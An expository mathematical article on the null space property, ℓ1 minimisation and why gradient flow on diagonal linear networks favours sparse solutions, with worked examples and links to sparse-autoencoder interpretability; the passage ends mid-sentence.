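# The null space property and the recovery of sparse features by gradient-trained networks

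## What it means to recover sparse features

Sparse recovery means finding a solution with few nonzero entries to a system of linear equations that has more unknowns than equations. Such a system usually has infinitely many solutions. A computationally efficient way to choose one is to take the solution whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. The null space property is a condition on the system's matrix that holds exactly when this method recovers every sufficiently sparse vector. The condition comes from signal processing, but it is relevant to machine learning because gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, ends close to the same solution in some simple networks, even though the training objective has no term that favors few features.

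Suppose we run a regression on 300 patients with 1,000 measurements each. The data form a matrix A with m = 300 rows, one per example (patient), and d = 1,000 columns, one per feature (measurement). A linear model has a vector x of coefficients, one per feature, and its predictions are the entries of Ax. It fits the observed outcomes y perfectly if Ax = y. If one such x exists, infinitely many do, because the *null space* of A, the set of all vectors v with Av = 0, has at least 700 dimensions. Adding any nonzero vector from the null space to x changes the coefficients but not the predictions on the 300 examples.

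A perfect fit with 300 features means little, because any 300 linearly independent columns of A can reproduce any outcomes, including random noise. A reader also cannot interpret each coefficient on its own, because a large positive one may only cancel several negative ones on related features. By contrast, five features have essentially no chance of fitting random noise perfectly, so a perfect fit with five is evidence of a real pattern. A reader can also check each of the five coefficients against what they know about the subject and calculate a prediction by hand.

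Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, give the standard definitions. The *support* of x is the set of positions where x is not zero, and x is *s-sparse* if its support has at most s positions. Trying every support is impractical at this size, because 1,000 features contain about 8 trillion sets of five. A practical method needs a substitute for counting nonzero entries, usually the *ℓ1 norm*, ‖x‖₁ = |x₁| + … + |x_d|. *Basis pursuit* chooses a solution of Ax = y with the smallest ℓ1 norm, called an *ℓ1 minimiser*. The *ℓ2 norm*, ‖x‖₂ = √(x₁² + … + x_d²), is ordinary length.

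Minimising the ℓ1 norm and minimising the ℓ2 norm can give different solutions. For example, with two examples and three features, let the columns of A be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and let y = (1, 0). The columns add up to zero, so the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), and every perfect fit has the form (1 + t, t, t). Its ℓ1 norm is |1 + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, giving (1, 0, 0), which uses one feature. The ℓ2 norm is smallest at t = −1/3, giving (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which uses all three. Small entries add very little to the ℓ2 norm because they are squared, so minimising it tends to spread the weight over many features.

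### What gradient descent chooses

*Gradient descent* lowers a loss by repeated steps against its gradient. For the squared error ½‖Ax − y‖₂² the step is

x_{k+1} = x_k − η Aᵀ(Ax_k − y),

where η is the step size. *Gradient flow* is the limit of ever smaller steps, a smooth path that satisfies dx/dt = −Aᵀ(Ax − y). Theorists often prove results for the flow first because it is easier to analyse, though a computer can only run the stepwise version.

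Every training step is a combination of the rows of A, which are perpendicular to the null space, so training doesn't change the part of x that lies in the null space. Chou and colleagues show that the flow from a start x₀ ends at A†y + (I − A†A)x₀, where A† is the pseudoinverse of A. This is the perfect fit nearest to x₀ in Euclidean distance. In the small example, training reaches zero loss from both starting points, but it ends at (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) when it starts from zero and at (5/3, 2/3, 2/3) when it starts from (1, 1, 1).

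*Implicit bias* is this tendency of a training method to reach some perfect fits rather than others without a penalty term in the loss. It depends on how the model's coefficients are parametrised as well as on the loss. A *diagonal linear network* predicts Ax, as ordinary regression does, but sets x = u^D − v^D entry by entry and trains u and v. If all the weights start equal and very small, gradient flow on this network ends near an ℓ1 minimiser. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a gradual shift from the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm as the starting weights grow. According to *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023), the starting weights must also shrink uniformly across the features, or the bias may not approach the plain ℓ1 norm.

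### When a person can inspect the result

We call a set of features *inspectable* if there are few enough to examine one by one, different training runs produce the same set, and a person can state what each feature means.

A model's size matters because it affects whether a reader can work through the model. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, count a model as simulatable if a human can reasonably look over all of it at once and calculate its output. Even a linear model stops being simulatable when it has very many features, as Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

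Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured the effect in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices using a linear model with either two features or eight, and saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The two models' rounded predictions agreed on ordinary apartments, so only the presentation varied. People who saw two coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict, and people who saw eight were worst, behind even those who saw none. Eight coefficients are already a burden for a layperson, and three hundred would be far too many. But seeing a short model's coefficients did not make people better at catching its mistakes. In the first two experiments, people who saw coefficients were less likely to correct an inflated price for an invented one-bedroom apartment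 with three bathrooms. The difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out the odd layout.

Reproducibility has an exact counterpart in regression, where it means that training runs from different initialisations select the same features. Gradient descent on ordinary least squares reaches a different solution whenever the null-space component of the initialisation changes. If the ℓ1 minimiser is unique and training approaches it from every sufficiently small uniform initialisation, all such runs select the same features.

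A trained network has no list of columns to compare, so researchers have to match directions instead. They often use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as sparse combinations of learned directions. One measure in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs two directions from different runs if the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them exceeds 0.7. Agreement between runs varies widely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that runs differing only in their random seed shared 30% of their features, for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Shi, Li and colleagues report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that Leask and colleagues (2025) found matches for 94% of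 directions in two much smaller dictionaries of 3,072 directions each.

The features that fail to recur may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur, but each run divides the same subspace differently. This suggests that the information is largely preserved across runs, but inspecting individual features is less reliable because a description of an unstable direction may not apply to the next run.

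Meaning is the hardest requirement to check. In regression, the column names supply it when the columns are simple quantities such as floor area, but Lipton noted that linear models lose this advantage when their inputs are heavily engineered. For directions in a network, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, recommend tests in which a person's answer can be wrong. In the word intrusion task, a rater must find the outlier in a set such as "one, two, three, elephant", where the other words all strongly activate the same feature. Among the results they compile, raters found the outlier 57% of the time with ordinary word vectors and 71% with sparse versions of them.

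A confident description of a direction is weak evidence by itself. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in the language model BERT. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets made up of random sentences. People can evidently find themes in most directions of that space, so a description needs testing on text other than the text that suggested it.

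### Three problems that share an equation

The equation Ax = y with a sparse x describes three different tasks, and the symbols change their meaning between them.

| Task | A | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among given features | data matrix, known | one coefficient vector, unknown | outcomes of all the examples |
| Reading which known features are active | dictionary of feature directions, known | strength of each feature on one input, unknown | activation vector for that input |
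| Learning the features | dictionary, unknown | strengths on each of many inputs, unknown | activation vectors for those inputs |

Choosing among given features is the regression problem above. The data fix the columns of A, and training recovers the coefficients by solving a single system for a single vector x.

Reading active features begins after training has finished. Here a *feature* is a direction in the space of a layer's activations that stands for one property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog" in the examples of Shi and colleagues. The *dictionary* A is the matrix with these directions as its columns. The activation vector y is the sum of the columns, each weighted by how strongly its property is present, and x is the vector of these weights. Networks can use more directions than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, so the system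 y = Ax has more unknowns than equations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents compressed sensing as the nearest classical analogue. Each new input changes x and y but not A.

The three columns of the small example can serve as such a dictionary, storing three features in two neurons. If all three features are active at strength 1, the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as when none is active, so no method can tell the two cases apart. This confusion cannot arise if at most one feature is ever active.

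*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that takes less computation than minimising an ℓ1 norm, for reading features that are either on or off. The rule computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is the dictionary, b is a vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a rule needs its own recovery conditions, because the null space property concerns basis pursuit, which is recovery by ℓ1 minimisation.

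Learning the features is harder because both the dictionary and the strengths are unknown. If many activation vectors form the columns of a matrix Y, the task is to find a dictionary A and a matrix of sparse strengths X with Y = AX. Klindt and colleagues stress that compressed sensing assumes the linear map is known, which they call unrealistic for neural activations. Sparse coding, the classical remedy, alternates between searching for sparse strengths with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the strengths fixed.

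A dictionary can fit the data well without containing the true features. For any invertible d × d matrix M, the dictionary AM with strengths M⁻¹X reproduces Y exactly as well as A with X. Some choices of M only reorder or rescale the features, which is harmless. The rest mix them, and only a sparsity requirement or some other assumption about the data can rule those out. The null space property cannot confirm that the features are correct either. It cannot be checked for the true dictionary, which is unknown, and a candidate dictionary may satisfy it even if its columns have nothing to do with the network, because Chou and colleagues show that random matrices with enough rows have even stronger properties with high probability.

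### What it would mean to predict training

Compressed sensing dates from the mid-2000s, when Donoho, and separately Candès, Romberg and Tao, showed how to reconstruct sparse signals from far fewer measurements than the signals have entries. Research on implicit bias accelerated from about 2017, as theorists tried to explain why networks with many more parameters than training examples still do well on new data.

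Diagonal linear networks connect the null space property to gradient training, and the property might help predict which feature set training will find and from what starting weights. Anyone with A and y can compute an ℓ1 minimiser without training a network. If a sufficiently sparse vector produced the data, the null space property guarantees that this vector is the unique ℓ1 minimiser. The prediction also needs an upper bound on the size of the starting weights.

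The small example has the property for vectors with one nonzero entry, so the prediction is (1, 0, 0). For depth D = 2, one can solve the gradient flow exactly. Let α be the *initialisation scale*, the starting value of every entry of u² and v². From α = 1, the flow ends at about (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), practically the ℓ2 answer. From α = 0.01 it ends at (0.91, −0.09, −0.09), and from α = 0.0001 at (0.99, −0.01, −0.01). The unwanted coefficients shrink with α but never reach zero, so a prediction about which features training finds also needs a threshold below which a coefficient counts as absent.

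In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) ask that such a theory make claims that simple, repeatable measurements can support. A forecast of this kind qualifies, because it can be checked by training the network and looking at the coefficients. They also expect successful theories to describe average behaviour more than worst cases. The null space property is a worst-case condition, because it holds only if basis pursuit recovers every s-sparse vector. When it fails, basis pursuit fails to recover at least one such vector, but the five features behind a particular data set may still be recoverable.

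## The null space property and ℓ1 minimisation

To solve basis pursuit, we write each candidate solution z as p − q, where p and q are non-negative vectors, and minimise the sum of all their entries subject to A(p − q) = y. This is a linear program, so it can be solved in polynomial time, whereas finding the solution with the fewest nonzero entries is NP-hard. Basis pursuit is the standard example of convex relaxation, which Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, describes as a way to turn intractable problems into solvable ones.

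The null space property (NSP) limits how much of a null-space vector can sit on a few positions. For a set S of positions, let v_S be the vector that agrees with v on S and is zero elsewhere, and let Sᶜ be the remaining positions. The matrix A has the NSP of order s if

‖v_S‖₁ < ‖v_{Sᶜ}‖₁

for every nonzero v in the null space and every S with at most s positions. Equivalently, the s largest entries of v (in absolute value) always hold less than half of its ℓ1 norm. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, work with this second form. When the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), as in the small example above, one entry holds a third of the norm and two entries hold two thirds. That matrix has the NSP of order 1 but not of order 2.

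The central theorem is that every s-sparse vector x is the unique ℓ1 minimiser for the outcomes y = Ax if and only if A has the NSP of order s. Chou and colleagues prove it in a few lines.

Suppose first that basis pursuit recovers every s-sparse vector. Take a nonzero v in the null space and a set S of at most s positions. Since Av = 0, v_S and −v_{Sᶜ} produce the same outcomes, and they are distinct because their difference, v, is nonzero. Since v_S is s-sparse, it is the unique minimiser for those outcomes, so ‖v_S‖₁ < ‖v_{Sᶜ}‖₁.

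Now suppose that the NSP holds. Let x have its support in S, let z be any other solution, and set v = x − z, which lies in the null space. Off S the entries of x are zero, so v_{Sᶜ} = −z_{Sᶜ}. Then

‖x‖₁ ≤ ‖x − z_S‖₁ + ‖z_S‖₁ = ‖v_S‖₁ + ‖z_S‖₁ < ‖v_{Sᶜ}‖₁ + ‖z_S‖₁ = ‖z‖₁,

so every other solution has a larger ℓ1 norm. The recovered vector is also the sparsest solution. Any rival with as few nonzero entries would be s-sparse too, so it would have to be the unique minimiser for the same outcomes.

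### Noise and approximate sparsity

Real coefficients are seldom exactly zero and real outcomes contain noise, so the theorem needs a version that tolerates small violations. Chou and colleagues use the *stable and robust NSP* of order s, with constants 0 < ρ < 1 and τ > 0:

‖z_S‖₁ ≤ ρ‖z_{Sᶜ}‖₁ + τ‖Az‖₂

for every vector z, inside the null space or not, and every S with at most s positions. On the null space the last term vanishes, which leaves the ordinary NSP with a margin.

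Let y = Ax + e, where the noise e has length at most η, and let x̂ minimise the ℓ1 norm among all z with ‖Az − y‖₂ ≤ η. Then

‖x − x̂‖₁ ≤ [2(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] σ_s(x) + [4τ/(1 − ρ)] η,

where σ_s(x) is the sum of the absolute values of all but the s largest entries of x. If x is exactly s-sparse and there is no noise, the right side is zero and recovery is exact. Otherwise the margin matters a great deal. At ρ = 0.5 the factor in front of σ_s(x) is 6, and at ρ = 0.9 it is 38.

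### How many examples are enough

Proofs that a matrix has the NSP usually go through a stronger condition. The *restricted isometry property* (RIP) of order s with constant δ_s requires

(1 − δ_s)‖z‖₂² ≤ ‖Az‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖z‖₂²

for every s-sparse z. The matrix then nearly preserves the length of sparse vectors, although it sends many other vectors to zero. If δ_{2s} < 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, then A has the stable and robust NSP of order s. The order doubles because the difference between two s-sparse vectors can have 2s nonzero entries. Tillmann and Pfetsch cite an earlier version of the result that needed δ_{2s} < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, and Chou and colleagues report that 1/√2 is the best possible threshold.

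The RIP is sufficient for the NSP but not necessary. Multiplying A by 10 does not change its null space, so the NSP still holds, but it multiplies ‖Az‖₂² by 100, so the RIP fails.

The number of examples m has a simple lower limit. A null space of dimension at least d − m always contains a nonzero vector with at most m + 1 nonzero entries. The s largest of these hold at least s/(m + 1) of its ℓ1 norm, so the NSP of order s fails unless m ≥ 2s. With 2s well-chosen examples an exhaustive search could already identify every s-sparse vector, but it would not tolerate noise. For error bounds of the kind above, Chou and colleagues give the requirement

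m ≥ C s log(ed/s),

where C is a constant that does not depend on s or d, and e ≈ 2.718. Random matrices reach this order. If the entries of A are independent Gaussian variables, then (1/√m)A has RIP constant δ_s ≤ δ with probability at least 1 − ε once m ≥ Cδ⁻²(s log(ed/s) + log(1/ε)), for a suitable C.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the intuition that vectors in a random null space rarely concentrate on a few entries. For Gaussian matrices, it uses Gordon's theorem, which bounds the probability that a random subspace meets a given set of directions. Here the set contains the directions that would violate the null space property, which are those with half or more of their ℓ1 norm on s entries.

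For five relevant features among 1,000, s log(ed/s) is about 31. Doubling the number of candidates to 2,000 raises it only to 35, while doubling the number of relevant features to ten raises it to 56. Adding irrelevant features therefore requires few extra examples, at least when the features are independent. In one experiment in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (Matt and Stöger, 2025), basis pursuit recovered a vector with five nonzero entries among 300 from 60 Gaussian examples. For that vector, s log(ed/s) is about 25.

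Nobody knows a deterministic way to construct matrices that provably satisfy the RIP with this few rows. The best known deterministic constructions need a number of rows that grows almost like s². A data set is rarely a Gaussian matrix, so the theorem shows that matrices with this few rows can satisfy the RIP, but not that the 300 patients' measurements do.

### From all supports to one solution

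It is difficult to check whether a given matrix has the null space property. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that, when s is part of the input, it is NP-hard to compute the largest share of a null-space vector's ℓ1 norm that s entries can hold. Their proof concerns whether this share can reach 1, and they left open the complexity of deciding whether it stays below 1/2, the threshold for recovery. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and Mixon, 2012) showed that testing the RIP is also NP-hard.

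An easier check uses the *mutual coherence* μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different columns. A classical result guarantees recovery of every s-sparse vector when s < (1 + 1/μ)/2. Tillmann and Pfetsch note that the values of s this allows are often too small to be useful. In a Gaussian matrix with 300 rows and 1,000 columns, some pair of columns typically has a cosine a little under 0.3, so the guarantee covers at most two active features.

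Someone who has already solved basis pursuit needs less than the NSP, because only one solution is in question. Let g be that solution, S its support and σᵢ = ±1 the sign of gᵢ. Moving from g a small distance t > 0 along a null-space vector n gives another perfect fit, with norm

‖g + tn‖₁ = ‖g‖₁ + t(Σ_{i∈S} σᵢnᵢ + ‖n_{Sᶜ}‖₁).

The first term in the brackets can be negative, which is a saving on the support. The second is the cost of using features that g leaves out. Matt and Stöger define the null space constant as the largest ratio of saving to cost,

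ϱ = max (−Σ_{i∈S} σᵢnᵢ) / ‖n_{Sᶜ}‖₁,

over all nonzero n in the null space. They prove that ϱ < 1 whenever g is the unique ℓ1 minimiser. Conversely, suppose that ϱ < 1 and that the columns in S are linearly independent, so that no nonzero null-space vector has its whole support in S. Then the norm rises in every direction from g. Since the norm is convex, g is the unique minimiser among all solutions, however far away. The same constant later sets how fast training approaches g as the starting weights shrink.

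Multiplying n by a positive number does not change the ratio, so one can fix the cost at no more than 1 and maximise the saving:

maximise −Σ_{i∈S} σᵢnᵢ subject to An = 0 and ‖n_{Sᶜ}‖₁ ≤ 1.

The same split into non-negative parts as before turns this into a linear program. With five selected features out of 1,000, it has 1,995 variables, which ordinary solvers can easily handle.

Every linear program has a dual, and when an optimum exists the two have the same optimal value. The dual of this one is a minimisation over vectors w, with one weight wⱼ per example, where every selected column i must have inner product σᵢ with w. The smallest possible value of the largest absolute inner product between w and an unselected column is ϱ. Any w that meets this constraint and keeps the absolute inner products with all unselected columns strictly below 1 therefore proves that ϱ < 1. The optimisation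 literature, including Lu's textbook, calls such a w a dual certificate.

A condition between the NSP and ϱ fixes one support S and covers all its sign patterns. It requires ‖v_S‖₁ ≤ c‖v_{Sᶜ}‖₁ for every v in the null space, with a constant c < 1. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) uses this condition in a study of large training steps.

| Condition | What it covers | Computation |
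|---|---|---|
| NSP of order s | every support of at most s positions, with all signs | constant is NP-hard to compute in general |
| NSP for one support of size s | one support, with all signs | 2^(s−1) linear programs |
| ϱ < 1 | one support with one choice of signs | one linear program |

Checking the NSP by brute force for five features among 1,000 would take about 130 trillion linear programs, while checking it for one support takes 16. The value of ϱ does not depend on the sizes of the coefficients, so one calculation covers every vector with the same support and signs. If all coefficients must be non-negative, a weaker condition is enough for recovery, which matters for reading active features.

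### A three-column example

Sanyal and colleagues study a system small enough to solve by hand. The matrix A has rows (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), and we take y = (1, 1). Its null space consists of the multiples of h = (1/√2, 1/√2, −1), so every perfect fit has the form

(t/√2, t/√2, 1 − t).

At t = 0 the vector is (0, 0, 1), which uses one feature and has ℓ1 norm 1. At t = 1 it is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which uses the other two features and has ℓ1 norm √2. For 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 the ℓ1 norm is 1 + (√2 − 1)t, and outside this range it is greater than 1, so (0, 0, 1) is the unique ℓ1 minimiser. The ℓ2 norm is smallest at t = 1/2, where all three features are in use. All three columns have the same length, so a difference in scale does not explain why (0, 0, 1) has the smallest ℓ1 norm.

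For (0, 0, 1), moving along h reduces the third feature's contribution to the ℓ1 norm by 1 and increases that of the first two by a total of 2/√2 = √2. Moving along −h reduces neither contribution. Hence ϱ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. The partner program gives the same number, because the weights w = (1/2, 1/2) have inner product 1 with the third column and √2/2 with each of the others.

Moving from (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) along −h reduces the first two features' contribution to the ℓ1 norm by √2 ≈ 1.414 and increases the third's by only 1, so this solution cannot be a minimiser.

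The largest entry of h holds 1/(1 + √2) ≈ 41% of its ℓ1 norm, which is less than half, so the matrix has the NSP of order 1. The RIP theorem does not cover this case, because after division by √2 the matrix has δ₂ = 1/√2 and the theorem requires δ₂ < 1/√2.

The NSP of order 2 fails because the null vector's two largest entries hold 71% of its ℓ1 norm. Basis pursuit still recovers vectors with two nonzero entries for six of the twelve combinations of support and signs. For example, (1, 0, 1) has ϱ ≈ 0.41 and is the unique minimiser for its outcomes, while (1, 0, −1) has the same support but ϱ ≈ 2.41, and recovery fails.

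### A unique minimiser can be the wrong one

The condition ϱ < 1 does not establish which coefficients produced the outcomes. If the true coefficients in the example were (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the outcomes would still be (1, 1), ϱ would still be 0.707, and basis pursuit would still return (0, 0, 1). That answer would be the unique minimiser but would contain none of the correct features.

To conclude that the minimiser is the true vector, we need an assumption about the true vector, for instance that it is s-sparse, where A has the NSP of order s. A very sparse solution can support such an assumption. Suppose any 300 columns of the patients' matrix are linearly independent, as is typical for continuous measurements without exact relationships. Then every nonzero null-space vector has at least 301 nonzero entries. If basis pursuit finds a perfect fit with five features, any other perfect fit must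 use at least 296, so the true rule is either the five-feature one or a very complicated one.

This reasoning fails when the outcomes are noisy, because a perfect fit must reproduce the noise too. Matt and Stöger tested this on their problem with 60 examples and 300 features, five of them true, by adding noise of 3%, 10% and 40% of the length of the clean outcomes. The ℓ1 minimiser was the true vector without noise, but with noise it was a different vector with a much larger support. They inferred that ϱ was then close to 1 from how slowly the solutions approached the minimiser as the starting weights shrank. Their explanation is that a less sparse minimiser has more directions in which the ℓ1 norm falls, so a random null space comes closer to one of them.

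When the outcomes contain continuous random noise, a unique minimiser almost surely has exactly 60 nonzero entries. It has at most 60 because the columns it uses are linearly independent, and at least 60 because the outcomes almost surely do not lie in the span of fewer columns. At least 55 of the selected features are therefore false, even though ϱ is below 1.

The earlier error bound allows the fit to miss the outcomes by η, so it does not apply directly to a perfect fit, but a similar bound holds for the coefficients. If Aw = e for some vector w, then x + w is a perfect fit that differs from the s-sparse vector x by w. The stable NSP then limits the total error to (1 + 2(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))‖w‖₁, which is 7‖w‖₁ at ρ = 0.5. When a small w can reproduce the noise, the false coefficients are small, and a threshold may remove most of them.

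### Duplicate and correlated features

If columns i and j of A are identical, the vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere lies in the null space. Each nonzero entry accounts for half of the vector's ℓ1 norm, and the NSP requires less than half, so the property fails even at order 1. A coefficient of 1 on feature i fits the data exactly as well as a coefficient of 1 on feature j, or any split between them, and all these solutions have the same ℓ1 norm. The linear program returns ϱ = 1 for either single-feature solution.

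Matt and Stöger also analyse gradient flow on a diagonal linear network when the ℓ1 minimiser is not unique. As the starting weights shrink, its solution approaches a particular minimiser with the largest possible support. For two identical columns, their formulas give an equal split, so the trained model contains two features at half strength, although one at full strength would fit the data equally well.

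Duplicate columns do not by themselves prevent ℓ1 minimisation from recovering a solution that uses neither of them. Tillmann and Pfetsch give a matrix with rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), whose first two columns are equal. Its null space contains only the multiples of (1, −1, 0, 0). If the outcomes equal the third column, the unique minimiser is (0, 0, 1, 0), with ϱ = 0, even though the matrix fails the NSP at every order.

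The choice of units can arbitrarily determine which of two duplicate features basis pursuit selects. If one column records height in metres and another records the same heights in centimetres, the second needs a coefficient 100 times smaller, so basis pursuit selects it. Scaling all columns to the same norm first is sensible if the selected features are to be interpreted.

Strong correlation has a milder effect than duplication. Take three columns of length 1, namely (1, 0), (r, √(1 − r²)) and (0, 1), so that r is the cosine between the first two. The null space consists of the multiples of (r, −1, √(1 − r²)). For the solution (1, 0, 0),

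ϱ = r / (1 + √(1 − r²)),

which is 0.63 at r = 0.9, 0.87 at r = 0.99 and 0.96 at r = 0.999. Basis pursuit still finds the right feature in each case, but the margin disappears as the columns merge. The RIP guarantee gives out much sooner. For two columns of length 1, the difference of the two has squared length 2(1 − r), which forces δ₂ ≥ r, so the theorem covers no pair with a cosine of 0.71 or more.

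The signs matter more when both correlated features are relevant. At r = 0.9, basis pursuit easily recovers (1, 1, 0), which has ϱ ≈ 0.23. It fails to recover (1, −1, 0), which has ϱ ≈ 4.4, and returns roughly (0.1, 0, −0.44). If an outcome depends on the difference between two similar measurements, such as morning and evening blood pressure, ℓ1 minimisation may attribute most of the effect to a third feature that resembles the difference.

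## Why gradient descent on diagonal networks favours a small ℓ1 norm

Gradient descent on a diagonal linear network with small starting weights ends near an ℓ1 minimiser because large coefficients move quickly and those near zero hardly move. This happens because a coefficient's speed in a diagonal network of depth 2 or more depends on its current size as well as the gradient, whereas in ordinary regression it depends only on the gradient.

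Each layer of a linear network multiplies its input by a weight matrix. In a diagonal network, these matrices have nonzero entries only on the diagonal, so each feature has its own chain of D weights and does not mix with the others until the final sum. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) show in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that, for D = 2, if the weights in a chain start with equal magnitudes, their magnitudes stay equal, so their product is a power of a single weight.

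The model x = u^D − v^D needs two powers for each feature because a weight that starts positive never crosses zero, so u^D alone could represent only non-negative coefficients. Subtracting v^D also allows every coefficient to start at zero while the weights are positive. If the weights started at zero, their gradient would be zero and they would never change.

### Solving the flow at depth 2

For D = 2 the coefficients are xᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and every weight starts at √α. Let g = Aᵀ(Ax − y) be the gradient of the loss ½‖Ax − y‖₂² with respect to x. By the chain rule, gradient flow on the weights satisfies

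duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2gᵢvᵢ.

Each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size. When one of the pair grows, the other shrinks by the same factor, so the product uᵢvᵢ stays at α. It follows that uᵢ² + vᵢ² = √(xᵢ² + 4α²), and the coefficient moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = −4√(xᵢ² + 4α²) gᵢ.

Ordinary gradient flow has dxᵢ/dt = −gᵢ, so the factor 4√(xᵢ² + 4α²) acts like a separate step size for each coefficient. With α = 0.0001, this step size is 0.0008 for a coefficient at zero and about 4 for a coefficient at 1, which is 5,000 times larger.

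The weight equations have an exact solution. Integrating them gives uᵢ² = α exp(−4∫gᵢ dt) and vᵢ² = α exp(4∫gᵢ dt). Because the matrix A does not change during training, we can take Aᵀ outside the integral and collect the rest in a vector ν = −4∫(Ax − y) dt. This vector has one entry per example, which is proportional to the prediction error on that example, summed over training. Subtracting the two squares gives

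x = 2α sinh(Aᵀν),

where sinh(s) = (eˢ − e⁻ˢ)/2 acts on each entry.

The exponentials turn moderate differences between the entries of Aᵀν into large differences between the coefficients. In the small example from the introduction, the three columns add up to zero, so the three entries of Aᵀν do too. Features 2 and 3 have equal coefficients in every perfect fit, so each of their entries is −½ times the entry of feature 1. With α = 0.0001, feature 1 reaches a coefficient near 1 when its entry is about 9.2. The other two entries are then −4.6, half as large in size, but the corresponding coefficients are only −0.01, about a hundred times smaller than that of feature 1.

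### The function that training minimises

Inverting the formula gives arsinh(x/2α) = Aᵀν. Now consider the function whose gradient is the left side,

H_α(x) = Σᵢ [xᵢ arsinh(xᵢ/2α) − √(xᵢ² + 4α²)].

If training ends at a perfect fit, the endpoint minimises H_α among all solutions of Ax = y. For any direction n in the null space of A, the slope of H_α along n at the endpoint is ⟨Aᵀν, n⟩ = ⟨ν, An⟩ = 0. Since H_α is strictly convex, only its minimiser on the solution set can have zero slope in every such direction. We don't need the value of ν, which would be hard to compute. Woodworth and colleagues use this as a general method. They solve the flow up to an unknown ν, invert the result, and integrate to find the function that training minimises.

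A function in this role is a *potential*. Differentiating arsinh(x/2α) = Aᵀν with respect to time gives

d/dt ∇H_α(x) = −4g.

The loss gradient here changes ∇H_α(x), which determines x, instead of changing x directly as in ordinary gradient flow. This is *mirror flow*, the continuous-time version of mirror descent. The factor 4 affects only the speed. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives general conditions under which gradient flow on one set of parameters is a mirror flow on another. The potential then depends on the parametrisation and the starting weights, but not on the loss. The main condition is that moving the weights along the gradients of different coefficients gives the same result in any order. Diagonal networks satisfy it because no two coefficients share a weight.

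Mirror flow also has a geometric description. The *Bregman divergence* of a convex function F is

D_F(p, q) = F(p) − F(q) − ⟨∇F(q), p − q⟩,

the height of F at p above its tangent plane at q. If F is ½‖x‖₂², the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance. For other functions it is usually not symmetric in p and q, but for a strictly convex F it is positive unless the two points coincide.

Chou and colleagues calculate how this distance changes during training, for networks with non-negative coefficients. For the signed network of depth 2, the same calculation shows that every solution z of Az = y satisfies

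d/dt D_{H_α}(z, x(t)) = −4‖Ax(t) − y‖₂².

The right side does not contain z, so the distance to every solution shrinks at the same rate. The flow converges to the solution whose distance reaches zero, which must be the one that was closest at the start. Training begins at x = 0, where ∇H_α is zero, so the closest solution is the one with the smallest H_α. This distance depends on the parametrisation and on α.

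### From the ℓ2 norm to the ℓ1 norm

The shape of H_α depends on how large the coefficients are compared with α. For a coefficient much smaller than α, the potential exceeds its minimum by about xᵢ²/(4α). If all coefficients are this small, minimising the potential means minimising the ℓ2 norm. For a coefficient much larger than α, the increase is about

|xᵢ| log(1/α) + |xᵢ|(log|xᵢ| − 1).

As α shrinks, the first term grows and the second does not. The potential divided by log(1/α) therefore approaches the ℓ1 norm.

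We can see the change by comparing one coefficient of 1 with two coefficients of ½. The two vectors have the same ℓ1 norm, but the single coefficient has twice the squared ℓ2 norm. The single coefficient raises H_α above its minimum by 97% more than the pair does at α = 1, and by 9% more at α = 0.0001. The increase is larger at every α, so concentrating the same ℓ1 norm in fewer coefficients never lowers H_α. A sparse solution has a lower H_α than a less sparse one only when its ℓ1 norm is smaller by enough to outweigh the second term.

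The second term also determines which solution training approaches when several minimise the ℓ1 norm. At depth 2, training approaches the minimiser with the smallest Σ|xᵢ| log|xᵢ|, which favours an even spread. This explains the equal split between identical columns in Matt and Stöger's analysis.

Woodworth and colleagues describe the two extremes as the kernel regime and the rich regime. The *tangent kernel* measures how strongly a training step on one example changes the prediction on another. For two examples with feature values a and a′, it equals

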